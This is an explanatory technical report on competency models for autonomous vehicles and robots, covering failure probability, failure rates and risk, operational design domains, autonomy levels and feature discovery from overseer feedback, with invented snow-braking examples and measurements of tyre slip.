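# Competency models for autonomous systems: failure probability and failure risk under given conditions

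## What a competency model states

A competency model describes how well an autonomous system performs a task under particular conditions. It is a function that takes the task, the conditions and the version of the system as inputs, and outputs the system's efficiency, the probability that it fails and the expected harm from its failures. Engineers build such models for self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that choose their own actions. Engineers use the models to decide where a machine may work, how fast it should go and whether a person has to watch it.

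In this invented example, a small delivery vehicle drives itself around a town with cold winters. It slides past its stopping point once in 100,000 miles on dry asphalt and once in 500 miles on packed snow. If 95 of every 100 miles are dry and the other 5 are snowy, the average failure rate is about one slide in 9,100 miles. That average is correct, but it is eleven times too high for dry asphalt and eighteen times too low for snow. A dispatcher who relied on it during a snowstorm would badly underestimate the chance of a slide.

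The average also changes when the vehicle's brakes, tyres and software stay the same. In a hard winter, with half the miles on snow, it becomes about one slide in 1,000 miles.

### Inputs and outputs

A task is a job with a defined end, such as carrying a parcel from the depot to a door, or stopping before a line. The state features, written x, are the measurable properties of the environment and the system on which performance depends, such as friction, light, load or speed. The action, written a, is what the system does, such as braking now at a given pressure. Engineers usually care about a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state ("no faster than 15 mph on snow"), and then a stands for the policy. A vehicle's current speed is a state feature, while slowing down is an action. A software update can change the policy, so every figure in the model applies to only one version of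 the system.

Efficiency, E(x,a), is measured performance relative to the resources used. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) include trip time, energy, mission completion and commercial measures such as the throughput of a loading bay, and they call efficiency the most underspecified property in the academic literature on automated driving. An abandoned trip may also count as a failure, so whoever builds the model has to decide whether completion belongs under efficiency or failure. Leaving efficiency out would be worse, because the model would then not show what is lost when a vehicle avoids sliding by never leaving the depot.

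Failure probability, p(x,a), is the chance that a defined failure occurs in one trial, demand or mile. It has no units and lies between 0 and 1, but it is meaningful only for a specified trial, because 0.0005 per stop and 0.0005 per mile are different claims. Failure rate, λ(x,a), is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile. It can exceed 1, since a bad enough vehicle could average three slides per mile.

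Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by how often the demand occurs gives a failure rate. PTC's *Reliability Function*, a help page from an engineering-software company, warns that some failures depend more on events, such as switching, than on time. Braking failures are like this, because a vehicle can slide past a stop only when it has to make one. Suppose the delivery vehicle makes four stops a mile and slides on snow with probability 0.0005 per stop. Its failure rate on snow is then 4 × 0.0005 = 0.002 per mile, or 0.03 per hour at 15 mph.

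| Invented figures for the delivery vehicle | Dry asphalt, 30 mph | Packed snow, 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency E, as minutes per mile | 2 | 4 |
| Failure probability p, per stop | 0.0000025 | 0.0005 |
| Failure rate λ, per mile | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Failure rate λ, per hour | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Failure risk is the expected harm, Σ pₖ(x,a) × sₖ, where k runs over the kinds of failure and sₖ is the severity of each. It is measured in harm per trial or per mile, such as dollars per trip or injuries per million miles. Two tasks can have the same probability of failure but different risks. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which uses a doughnut truck as its running example, notes that software able to deliver doughnuts is just as likely to be able to deliver medical supplies. The probability of failure is the same for both deliveries, but the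 risk is higher for the medical supplies if a hospital is waiting for them, because a failure would do more harm.

### From a rate to the chance of finishing a trip

Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics for components long ago. Let T be the time of the first failure. In the notation of the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), reliability is R(t) = P(T > t), the probability of lasting beyond time t, and the probability of failure by then is F(t) = 1 − R(t). The failure rate, or hazard, at time t is the density of failures f(t) divided by the probability of lasting that long: h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)], as in IEEE's *Hazard Function*. Iyer (1999) derived reliability from the hazard in a University of Illinois lecture. Since f is the rate at which R falls, h = −R′/R. Integrating both sides from 0 to t, with R(0) = 1, gives R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

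The Corps's engineers treat h as a function of a component's age. PTC's constant λ applies only under specified temperature, stress and environment, so the textbook rate was conditional all along, with the conditions held still. A vehicle drives through its conditions. A competency model therefore makes the rate depend on them, and the conditional reliability of a trip is

R = exp(−∫λ(x(t)) dt),

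where x(t) is the sequence of conditions along the route and the policy stays fixed.

Say the delivery vehicle drives six miles on dry asphalt at 30 mph, which takes 0.2 hours, and then two miles on packed snow at 15 mph, which takes 0.133 hours. With only two surfaces the integral is a sum of two terms:

0.0003 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.133 = 0.00006 + 0.00400 = 0.00406

So R = exp(−0.00406) = 0.99595, and about one trip in 247 includes a slide. The snowy quarter of the distance accounts for 98.5% of the expected slides. With the average rate of one slide in 9,100 miles, the estimate would have been about one trip in 1,140.

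The formula assumes that, once x is known, the last mile provides no further information about the next one. Snow that packs into the tyre treads breaks this assumption unless the state features include the condition of the tyres.

The same formula converts a rate into a probability. Write Λ for the expected number of failures over the whole exposure (0.00406 on the route above). The probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−Λ), which is Λ − Λ²/2 plus smaller terms. For small Λ the two are nearly equal, and someone who reads Λ as a probability overstates it by a fraction of about Λ/2. At Λ = 0.1 that is an error of 5%. It gets worse quickly:

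| Miles on packed snow | Expected slides, Λ | Probability of at least one slide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.86 |

"One slide in 500 miles" is an average. Some stretches of that length contain two or three slides, and 37% contain none. A probability p of failure over a time t corresponds to a constant rate of λ = −ln(1 − p)/t.

### Where the vehicle may drive, and who is watching

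The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system and to which its safety claim applies. Shinde and colleagues point out that an ODD specification covers where a system may operate but not what it must be able to do there. They build on the PEGASUS project's ODD model, which divides a driving environment into six layers, from road geometry to digital information. The fifth layer includes road friction, weather and light.

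An ODD sets a boundary on operating conditions, while a competency model gives a number, such as a failure probability, for each set of conditions inside or outside that boundary. The boundary is hard to place. Rain ranges from light to heavy, and a report from the US Department of Transportation lists both this variability and the difficulty of defining limits among the challenges of specifying an ODD. If the delivery vehicle's failure probability rises smoothly as friction falls, there is no natural friction limit, so the limit depends on how much failure someone decides is acceptable.

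The operational profile is the share of use that falls in each condition, such as the split of 95 dry miles to 5 snowy ones. It depends on the customers and the weather, while the competency model depends on the vehicle. Calculating an overall failure rate requires both.

Unsupervised operation means that no human is watching and ready to intervene. European Union rules on driver assistance, available in the EUR-Lex legal database, distinguish two kinds of system on this basis. A driver must keep supervising an assistance system. Only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because by definition it can manage every situation reasonably expected within its ODD without further input. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN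 News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato et al., 2020) distinguishes four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, a human performs the action. Under verified autonomy, the machine must get approval before it acts. Under supervised autonomy, it acts while a human stands ready to override it, and under unsupervised autonomy it acts with no human in the loop. In the paper's equations, what happens next under supervised autonomy is a mixture of the machine's own behaviour and that of the human who takes over. Under unsupervised autonomy, only the machine's term remains.

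A thousand miles without a failure, driven with a safety driver on board, are evidence about the vehicle and driver together. Estimating the failure probability of the vehicle alone requires working out what would have happened without each of the driver's interventions.

### Uncertainty about a trial and uncertainty about the probability

Even if engineers knew for certain that the delivery vehicle slides on snow with probability 0.0005 per stop, they could not know whether the next stop would end in a slide, and further testing would not help them predict it. Statisticians use the term "aleatory" for this uncertainty about the outcome of one trial.

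Now suppose they know only that the vehicle has made 20 stops on snow without a slide. They are then uncertain about the failure probability itself (epistemic uncertainty). A vehicle a hundred times worse, with a slide probability of 0.05, would still make 20 clean stops 36% of the time. Watching more stops does reduce this uncertainty.

A bare number such as "99% reliable" mixes the two up. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), an announcement from the US Defense Department's research agency, gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car tells people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

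Suppose the first car made 100 errors in 1,000 trials and the second made one error in 100. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range constructed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, puts the error probability between 8.2% and 12% for the first car and between 0.03% and 5.4% for the second. If the two records come from similar nights, the rider can easily choose the second car, because even the top of its range is below the bottom of the first car's. But the second car's error probability is uncertain by a factor of about 200, compared with 1.5 for the first. Its record would not support a claim that it errs less than once in 100 trials.

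Whether uncertainty looks like chance also depends on which features x includes. Basich and colleagues describe a robot that can open "push" doors but not "pull" doors. If half the doors are "pull" doors and the robot cannot tell the two types apart, its failure probability at a door is one half and its failures look like chance. If it has a feature for the type of door, the probability is 0 for "push" doors and 1 for "pull" doors. Similarly, if x in a braking model does not include whether there is ice under the snow, p(x,a) is an average over icy and ice-free stretches and has the same fault as the average over dry and snowy roads.

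### Other meanings of competency

In January 2019, DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which has since ended. It wanted learning systems that could assess their own performance as conditions changed and report it to the people working with them, a broader aim than a table of failure probabilities. DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* lists things that machine-learning systems could not communicate, including their likelihood of success under specific conditions, which is close to 1 − p(x,a). Four contractors (SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems) shared $20.9 million, according to trade-press coverage in an annotated copy of that document. The programme carried the term "competency model" into university robotics. UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020) announced research,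 with UMass Amherst and Charles River Analytics, on how robots can build such models of their own perception.

Elsewhere the word means something else, and a reader who carries a result from one usage to another can go badly wrong.

In the automated-driving industry, a competency is something a vehicle has demonstrated. Shinde and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer, follow the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, in defining a behavioural competency. It is a demonstrated capability to carry out a goal-oriented action in a stated operational design domain (ODD) context, with measurable outcomes that meet acceptance criteria. Braking is a manoeuvre, and changing lanes to avoid an obstacle is a behaviour. Changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap, measured against set thresholds, is a competency. They list 21 competencies as examples,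 including emergency braking.

A vehicle either has or lacks a competency in this sense. A delivery vehicle would probably pass a single snow test by stopping properly, whether its probability of sliding was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20. Engineers can turn a competency model into a list of passes and fails by setting a limit on the failure probability p, but they cannot recover the probabilities from the list. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies for Automated Driving System* (2021) makes the modest claim that behavioural competencies offer a "directional indication" of safety performance and a starting point for further assessment.

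Basich and colleagues define competence differently, as the least costly level of autonomy, such as "supervised", for a given state and action, assuming the system knows exactly how its human will respond. They state that this does not measure the machine's fundamental abilities. It depends on both the human and the machine. If one of two identical delivery vehicles has a nervous operator who overrides every stop on snow, the two may well differ in competence on this definition while sharing one competency model. In one of their simulations, a campus delivery robot ended up performing 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and leaving the other 12.5% to a human, which was the competent choice for those actions.

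This report's use of "competency" is closest to that of Israelsen and colleagues, who assess it as the degree to which an agent can achieve a desired set of outcomes or behaviours, judged against standards that an evaluator sets. They distinguish broad statements, which average over conditions ("the truck can safely navigate the city streets"), from contextualised ones. Their contextualised statement about a doughnut truck specifies a range of 80 km, a payload of 200 kg, a top speed of 50 km/h and a temperature band for its sensors. A competency model is in effect a large collection of contextualised statements with probabilities attached.

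Their "agent" is only the software (algorithms, models and data), and they count the hardware as part of the context. The delivery vehicle's tyres would therefore be a condition under which its software controls braking well or badly. In a competency model, by contrast, the system includes its tyres, so a change from summer to winter tyres produces a new version with its own failure probabilities.

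## Choosing the task, the failures and the conditions

Nobody can test the claim that a delivery vehicle "handles snow". It leaves out the vehicle's speed, the kind of snow, what the vehicle is trying to do and what would count as failing to do it. Here is one way to fill the gaps, again with invented figures:

> On level packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2 to 0.3, a vehicle travelling at 15 mph receives a command to stop at a line 15 metres ahead. It fails if it stops with its front bumper more than half a metre past the line. It is allowed to fail in at most one stop in 1,000.

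(The friction coefficient is the greatest braking force that the tyres can get from the road, divided by the vehicle's weight.)

Failure probability is measured per stop here, so engineers must specify which stops count. If the vehicle slides in five of 10,000 road stops, its failure probability is 0.0005. Including another 90,000 very slow stops in the depot yard, all without slides, lowers the probability to 0.00005, even though the brakes are no better. Engineers must also decide before testing how to count trials that end early. For example, if a test driver takes control two metres before the line, the trial could count as a failure, count as a success or be excluded.

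The list of failures needs the same care. A vehicle can spin sideways and still stop before the line, or brake so hard that the van behind hits it. If only overshoots count as failures, a vehicle that brakes violently at every shadow will appear reliable. A model that will later estimate risk also has to record slides of different severity as separate kinds of failure, because a slide of 60 centimetres into an empty crossing does less harm than a slide of five metres into traffic.

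People use "acceptance criterion" for either of the two limits in the statement above. The half-metre limit is part of the definition of a failure and applies to each stop, while the limit of one in 1,000 is a decision about how much failure to tolerate and applies to the whole record.

Shinde and colleagues give an example of the first kind of limit. Their vehicle changes lanes on a three-lane highway at night, in rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane 1.5 seconds from a collision. The vehicle passes if it keeps a minimum time to collision, stays under a limit on sideways acceleration and settles near the centre of the lane within three seconds. To account for rain and darkness, they raise the minimum time to collision by 20%, a figure they call illustrative.

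Raising the limit in rain makes sense as a safety rule, but in a competency model it can change the failure probability even when the vehicle's behavior stays the same. If the limit is 2 seconds in the dry and 2.4 in the rain, a vehicle that always leaves 2.2 seconds passes every dry trial and fails every wet one. Its failure probability rises from 0 to 1 only because the definition of failure changed. Engineers can avoid this by recording the time itself and applying whichever limit they need afterwards.

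### From the ODD to a list of behaviours

Stopping at a line is one task among many. In their August 2026 taxonomy, Shinde and colleagues derive 21 behaviours from the ODD. They start with the six PEGASUS layers and identify which ones dominate in each place where a truck works. On a highway these are lane geometry, traffic rules, other vehicles and high-speed conditions. City driving adds temporary changes to the road, pedestrians and cyclists. In a "hub", such as a freight depot, the dominant layers are the site's layout, its internal rules, the changing state of its docks and the digital messages that assign loading bays. This gives three domains, with eight behaviours for the highway, eight for the city and five for the hub.

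Each behaviour then gets a template with five fields:

- the trigger that starts it
- the conditions for entering and leaving it
- the objects and events that the vehicle has to detect
- the metrics for judging it
- the ODD conditions that make it harder

The paper also tags each behaviour by the kind of control it needs. In its table, nine are mainly about speed, six about steering and six about both.

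They produce tests by crossing the behaviours with the conditions. In their notation, a family of scenarios is S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω, where b is a behaviour and ω is one choice of values for all six layers. The symbol ⊗ means only "put this behaviour in these conditions". Emergency braking with a friction coefficient of 0.25 would be one family.

The list does not suit the delivery vehicle very well. Emergency braking is listed only under the highway domain, so a team that took only the urban and hub behaviours would omit the one that matters most on a snowy street. The paper explains how the layers lead to three domains but gives no rule for deriving behaviours from a domain, so two teams could start from the same layers and finish with different lists. Shinde and colleagues more or less concede this when they call the taxonomy illustrative and one of many ways to group behaviours. The text also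 wrongly describes the hub as having the highest proportion of behaviours that need both speed and steering control. In the table, that proportion is one in five, the lowest of the three domains.

The number 21 therefore does not measure completeness. Shinde and colleagues know of no public metric for how much of a behavioural specification a set of tests covers, and they leave the coverage score they propose to future work. They would also like to label stretches of fleet driving logs by behaviour and conditions, which would reveal combinations the fleet has never encountered. They found no formal specification of the transitions between behaviours, such as leaving the highway for a city street, in the literature they reviewed. They have used the taxonomy to specify a trajectory planner, which is evidence that engineers can build with it.

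### How much of the world to describe

Lists of conditions, like lists of behaviours, may be incomplete. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the ASAM OpenODD format sorts an ODD into scenery, environment and dynamic objects, each with attributes and sub-attributes. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, compares several such schemes, including one that the US road-safety agency drew up from more than 50 sources. He finds the overlap between them reassuring, but none is guaranteed to be complete. If a list omits an important condition, the people assuring the vehicle may never consider it.

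Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, explain why this is worse for autonomous machines. Engineers of a traditional machine can rely on a human operator to deal with the unexpected. Without one, they need to understand the hazardous situations before the machine starts work, but a complete description may be intractable in an open environment.

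The "context of safe operation" has three parts: a model of the domain, the machine's autonomous capabilities and its operating scenarios. Analysts have to consider the three together. For example, if the front lidar (a laser range sensor) fails on an airport shuttle, the consequences depend on the weather and on whether the shuttle is crossing a junction or approaching pedestrians.

Osborne and Hawkins begin the domain model with a rough description ("static objects, dynamic objects") and then repeat a cycle of design, description, safety analysis and safety requirements. Analysts add detail only when one of these steps reveals a need for it. Osborne and Hawkins reject classifying everything the machine could conceivably meet, such as people by height, age, clothing colour and headgear, or furniture by texture and opacity. Most of that detail would have no effect on safety, and designers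 might end up building detectors that nobody needs.

The team tried the approach on robots that carry small packages around a university office. The first domain model contained little more than rooms, corridors, stairs and a lift. Safety analysis then suggested that the sensors might miss some objects, so the team tested them on a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container under different light levels, colour temperatures and angles. No single sensor detected all three objects in every light. The team therefore added light to the model as a relevant feature and set a minimum set of sensors for robots working in the dark.

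The analysis also produced thresholds, such as 11 lux, roughly the light of a dim corridor. At or below that level, a robot whose lighting and infrared camera both failed would be effectively blind. The paper defines a "reduced" domain model for conditions in which a machine can carry on with restrictions, such as a lower top speed. It also calls for hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving the restricted mode, so that passing clouds do not switch the mode on and off.

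Osborne and Hawkins note that they have demonstrated the approach in only one application. More applications would not fix another weakness. The cycle keeps the description small enough to use but does not make it complete. Analysts add detail where they can imagine a problem, so a condition that nobody thinks of stays out of the model however many times they repeat the cycle.

### Cells and curves

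The simplest competency model is a table with one cell for each combination of conditions. Take five features (friction, speed, slope, load and light) and give each of them four values. The table then has 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, and each cell needs its own trials. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 stops in a winter, spread evenly over the cells, with a failure probability of 0.0005 throughout:

| Invented example | Cells | Stops per cell | Expected slides per cell |
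|---|---|---|---|
| Six features, four values each | 4,096 | 24 | 0.01 |
| Five features, four values each | 1,024 | 98 | 0.05 |
| Four features, four values each | 256 | 391 | 0.2 |
| Five features, two values each | 32 | 3,125 | 1.6 |

With 1,024 cells, nearly all would have no slides by the end of the winter, whether or not they were safe. Merging each feature's values into two puts 32 times as much data in each cell.

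Merging cells also hides differences in their failure probabilities. Suppose "packed snow" covers both firm snow, where the vehicle slides in 0.0001 of stops, and snow polished by traffic, where it slides in 0.0041. If 90% of stops are on firm snow, the merged figure is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0041 = 0.0005. This is about an eighth of the probability on polished snow and, like the average over dry and snowy roads, it changes with the mix. Cells are safe to merge when their failure probabilities are nearly equal or when the mix inside the merged cell will not change. Engineers seldom know either before collecting the data.

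The alternative is to keep the features continuous and fit a curve. A common choice is logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅

This equation has six numbers to estimate, compared with 1,024 in the table, and every trial helps to estimate all six. It is less flexible than the table because it assumes that each feature moves the failure probability steadily in one direction, by an amount (on this logarithmic scale) that does not depend on the other features.

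When a vehicle brakes, its probability of failing to stop in time goes from small to almost certain as friction drops through a narrow band. A vehicle at speed v that uses all the available grip needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 mph, that distance is 2.29/μ metres. The test statement allows 15.5 metres, so no braking system can stop the vehicle in time once μ drops below about 0.15. A curve fitted only to stops at μ between 0.2 and 0.3 would probably miss this sharp change in failure probability, and a cell covering 0.1 to 0.2 would combine conditions on both sides of it.

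Engineers can reduce both problems by replacing speed and friction with one feature, the required stopping distance divided by the available distance. This works because speed and friction affect the stop mainly through the distance they require. The cliff is then at a ratio of 1 for every speed. Using four bands of this ratio instead of the 16 combinations of speed and friction shrinks the table from 1,024 cells to 256, with much less loss than dropping a feature at random.

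### When a feature is missing

A forecast of snow can cover several different road conditions. *Adopting Road-Weather Open Data in Route Recommendation Engine* (2025) uses Finnish data that list friction, snow depth, surface temperature and salt separately. The paper assumes that additional snow beyond a depth of 10 centimetres makes little difference, and it gives the maximum penalty to roads with a friction value of 0.09. It leaves salt out of the weighting because salt's effect on the road already appears in the friction and surface readings. When features are related, it is sensible to choose the one closest to the failure.

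The formula above gives a vehicle travelling at 15 mph a stopping distance of 7.6 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.3 and 22.9 metres at 0.1. If the line is 15 metres away, the vehicle stops well before it at 0.3 but about eight metres past it at 0.1. If the log records both conditions only as "snow", the difference in outcome will appear random.

A log that records only "snow" can also mislead engineers about their own work. Suppose they test one software version in January on firm snow and the next in March on polished snow. With the invented figures above, the second version slides 41 times as often, so the update appears to have made braking much worse even if it didn't affect the brakes. If the snow conditions were reversed, a dangerous update could look like an improvement.

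### Finding missing features from human feedback

Outcomes that look random suggest that the model lacks a feature. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses such outcomes to search for missing features. Competence, as the paper defines it, also depends on the human overseer, so the robot has to predict whether that person will approve an action, disapprove it, override it or give no signal.

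The approach assumes that the overseer is consistent, giving the same response in the same situation with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. If a robot gets approval at only half of closed doors, its model probably leaves out something that the overseer can see, as with the "push" and "pull" doors described earlier. Adding a feature that the sensors already measure, such as door size, may show that the overseer always approves for light doors and always disapproves for heavy ones.

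The algorithm runs like this:

1. Find a state and action that the robot has met at least 30 times but for which it cannot predict any response with probability above 1 − δ. The paper calls such a state "indiscriminate".
2. Split the feedback records into 75% for training and 25% for checking.
3. Rank the features that the robot senses but does not use by how strongly they correlate with the feedback in that state.
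4. Retrain the predictor with the best candidate added.
5. Keep the new feature if accuracy on the held-out records improves by at least a set amount, α.

The paper gives δ as 0.95, which cannot be right. The most likely of the four possible responses always has a probability of at least 0.25, so no state could have all four at or below 0.05. Presumably 0.95 is the required confidence, 1 − δ.

In the experiment, a simulated robot delivered packages around a campus with crosswalks and doors. At the start, its model contained only the traffic at each crosswalk and whether each door was open. The simulated overseer also considered visibility at the crosswalk, the size of the door and whether it opened by pushing or pulling, and responded at random 5% of the time. The researchers planted decoys, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building.

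When the tasks varied, the robot with the search method learned to choose the right level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states, and it ignored the decoys. A robot with a fixed set of features improved by only a few percentage points. When every trip followed the same route, the method found no missing feature for crosswalks, because the robot used only one crosswalk and the visibility there never changed. A delivery fleet that drives the same streets every day would have the same problem.

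Basich, Svegliato and colleagues' *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* refined the algorithm and ran it for 200 simulated deliveries. The algorithm found all four missing features, including time of day, which stood in for pedestrian traffic that the robot could not measure. That substitute will mislead the robot on public holidays, when traffic doesn't follow its usual pattern. Both robots in this comparison began at about 93%, because most states contain no obstacle, so reaching 100% was a smaller gain than it sounds. The researchers also tried the method on a small physical robot, which eventually took a longer route through push doors after its overseer refused to let it open pull doors.

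Less of this carries over to failure probabilities than one might hope. In Basich, Svegliato and colleagues' *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), a cautious simulated passenger takes over when the car tries to overtake in snow, although snow has no effect on the car in that simulation. The method therefore adds the weather to the model, which is right for predicting when the passenger will take over but would be wrong for predicting crashes. Conversely, if the overseer cannot see ice, the feedback will not reflect it. The paper also assumes that the robot already has a good enough model of its own actions wherever it may act alone, which is what a competency model has to supply.

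The method also fails if it uses outcomes instead of feedback. At a slide probability of 0.0005, 30 stops produce 0.015 slides on average. A model that always predicts "no slide" is right 99.95% of the time, so the algorithm would never mark the state as indiscriminate, even if every slide happened on polished snow. Engineers looking for a missing feature need a measurement that varies from stop to stop, such as the stopping distance.

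Later research has mostly focused on the human's role. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, allow for several operators whose behaviour changes over time. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier technique in which a person demonstrates a new feature with a few short movements, such as moving a robot arm away from a position above a laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot identifies features on which people have given too little guidance and asks about them.

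*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to turn conversational corrections ("Don't spill coffee on my laptop!") into edits that add, broaden or remove a feature. In its two-dimensional navigation tests, a competing method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the task required only an addition, but 0.59 when it required broadening a feature.

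These methods learn what people want from a robot, and none of them estimates how often the robot fails. Still, the faults listed in the last paper also apply to competency models. A set of features may be incomplete, include irrelevant features, or describe the world at the wrong level of abstraction. "Snow" has the last fault because it is too broad. An engineer would add friction as a feature and then check whether "snow" still helps predict failure.

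### Two tests for a feature

A feature earns its place if it changes the system's performance and if the system can observe it in time to act. Hawkins makes a related distinction between limits on what a vehicle can perceive, such as low sun in a camera, and limits on how it can drive, such as longer stopping distances on water or ice. A feature can matter for either reason. Here is how some candidates for the braking model might fare:

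| Candidate feature | Does it change the chance of a slide? | Can the vehicle observe it in time? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Friction | Yes | Under the wheels, but not yet ahead | Keep, and look for a way to estimate it ahead |
| Load | Perhaps: it cancels out of the simple formula but may upset the brakes | Yes, at the depot | Test, then decide |
| Parcel colour | No | Yes | Drop |
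| Ice beneath the snow | Yes | Often not | Find a substitute or restrict operation |

Osborne and Hawkins apply similar reasoning to rain. They would monitor loss of friction and obscured sensors, because these are what endanger the machine and existing technology can detect them reliably. A weather forecast for an exact spot is much less dependable, and by the time rain has started it may be too late.

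Whether a warning comes "in time" depends on how the vehicle would respond. Suppose the delivery vehicle is doing 15 mph on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and the surface ahead is polished to 0.1. At 10 mph, it could stop within about 10 metres on the polished surface. Slowing from 15 to 10 mph takes 5 metres, and the vehicle travels another 3.4 metres during half a second of processing, so it must detect the polished stretch at least 8.4 metres before reaching it. A sensor that infers friction from wheel slip gives no advance warning, though it helps with the next stop.

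Ice under fresh snow is difficult to model because it changes performance a great deal and the sensors may miss it. The vehicle can still encounter ice even if the model leaves it out. Engineers can use a substitute, such as a thaw followed by a freeze in the past day, and check that it still works on new streets. They can also assume ice whenever the temperature allows it and accept slower deliveries. Or they can exclude icy days from the ODD, which works only if the vehicle or the dispatcher can identify them.

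## Measuring efficiency and slip on snow

The friction coefficient μ is the most important state feature for stopping on snow. It is hard to measure because a gentle stop uses only part of the available grip and doesn't show how much is left. Slip is easier to measure, but it differs from friction and is not a type of failure.

### Slip and friction

Slip is the difference between the speed of a tyre's surface and the speed of the vehicle over the ground. Engineers usually express it as a ratio:

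s = (ωr − v) / v

Here ω is the wheel's rotational speed, r is its radius and v is the vehicle's speed. If the vehicle travels at 10 m/s while the tyre's surface turns at 9 m/s, the slip ratio is −0.1, or 10% slip. The ratio is 0 for a freely rolling wheel and −1 for a locked wheel.

To measure slip, engineers need a vehicle speed that does not come from the slipping wheel. Tuutijärvi, Pirnes and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Longitudinal Tire Force Properties of Heavy Commercial Vehicle Tires on Snow*, measured this speed with a separate wheel behind a heavy test trailer. They pressed a truck tyre onto hard-packed snow under a known load, towed it at 10 km/h and raised the brake pressure until the tyre locked. They then divided the braking force by the load to get a friction value at each level of slip. A tyre for the steering axle gripped best at low slip, while tyres for the drive axle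 and the trailer gripped best at high slip.

The braking values are probably too low. Measured peak sideways grip was almost twice peak braking grip, although the two are usually about equal, and the researchers suspect that their brake locked the tyres too quickly for them to measure the true peak. The BSI standard *Road vehicles measurement of road surface friction* warns that its values may not agree with those from other methods. A team that fits a competency model to one instrument's readings should therefore be cautious about using the model with readings from another.

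A tyre has to slip a little to produce any braking force, and anti-lock brakes work by keeping slip near the level where grip is greatest. The delivery vehicle could slip throughout a stop and still halt five metres before the line, whereas it would fail if it braked too gently and rolled past the line with hardly any slip. In *冰雪环境下车辆自动紧急制动系统测试与评价方法研究*, a Chinese paper on testing emergency braking on ice and snow, Xi, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose judging a stop by whether the vehicle hits the target and how its body is oriented afterwards. Slip can help to predict or explain those outcomes.

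### The DRIVE study

DRIVE, short for Data-driven Robot Input Vector Exploration, is a protocol for learning how a vehicle responds to commands on a given surface. Samson, Larrivée-Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability*, tried it on two skid-steer robots, which turn by driving the wheels on one side faster than those on the other. The protocol works like this:

1. Find the highest wheel speeds and accelerations that the robot really allows, which may differ from the manufacturer's figures.
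2. Pick a speed for the left wheels and a speed for the right wheels at random from within those limits.
3. Hold the command for six seconds. The first two seconds capture the change from the previous motion, and the last four are meant to capture steady motion.
4. Repeat at least 150 times. If the robot nears the edge of the test area, an operator turns it back towards the centre and resumes the command.

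The random choice matters because human drivers tend to use only a small part of the range of possible commands.

The 470 kg Warthog robot drove on asphalt, grass, gravel, sand and an indoor ice rink. The 75 kg Husky drove on asphalt, grass and mud. Together they carried out 1,890 commands over 14.7 km, none of them on snow.

Samson and colleagues define slip as commanded motion minus actual motion, g = u − x, and calculate it separately for the wheels and the body. Encoders measured the wheels' speeds, an inertial sensor measured the body's rotation, and a lidar tracked the body's movement over the ground. On ice, the Warthog's wheels reached their commanded speeds, but its body never exceeded 2.5 m/s within the six seconds. A command of 4 m/s therefore produced at least 1.5 m/s of forward slip. This measure is broader than a tyre's slip ratio because it includes any shortfall caused by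 a weak motor or too little time to accelerate.

Forward and turning speeds have different units, so Samson and colleagues combine them as kinetic energy. Their unpredictability metric is

ρ = (4/π) × |arctan2(Kᵤ, Kₓ) − π/4|

where Kᵤ is the kinetic energy that the robot would have if it obeyed the command exactly, and Kₓ is the energy that it actually has, scaled down if it moves in the wrong direction. If the two are equal, the angle is π/4 and ρ is 0. If the robot does not move at all, ρ is 1. A robot told to drive straight at 4 m/s that manages 2.5 m/s has 39% of the commanded energy and scores 0.53.

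The metric ρ measures how far the robot departs from a model with no slip, whether or not the departure is the same each time, so "unpredictability" is a slightly misleading name for it. A robot that always moved at exactly half its commanded speed would be easy to predict, yet it would score 0.69 every time. Although ρ runs from 0 to 1, it is not a failure probability. The researchers use it as a stand-in for the likelihood of trouble and plot it against kinetic energy, their stand-in for severity.

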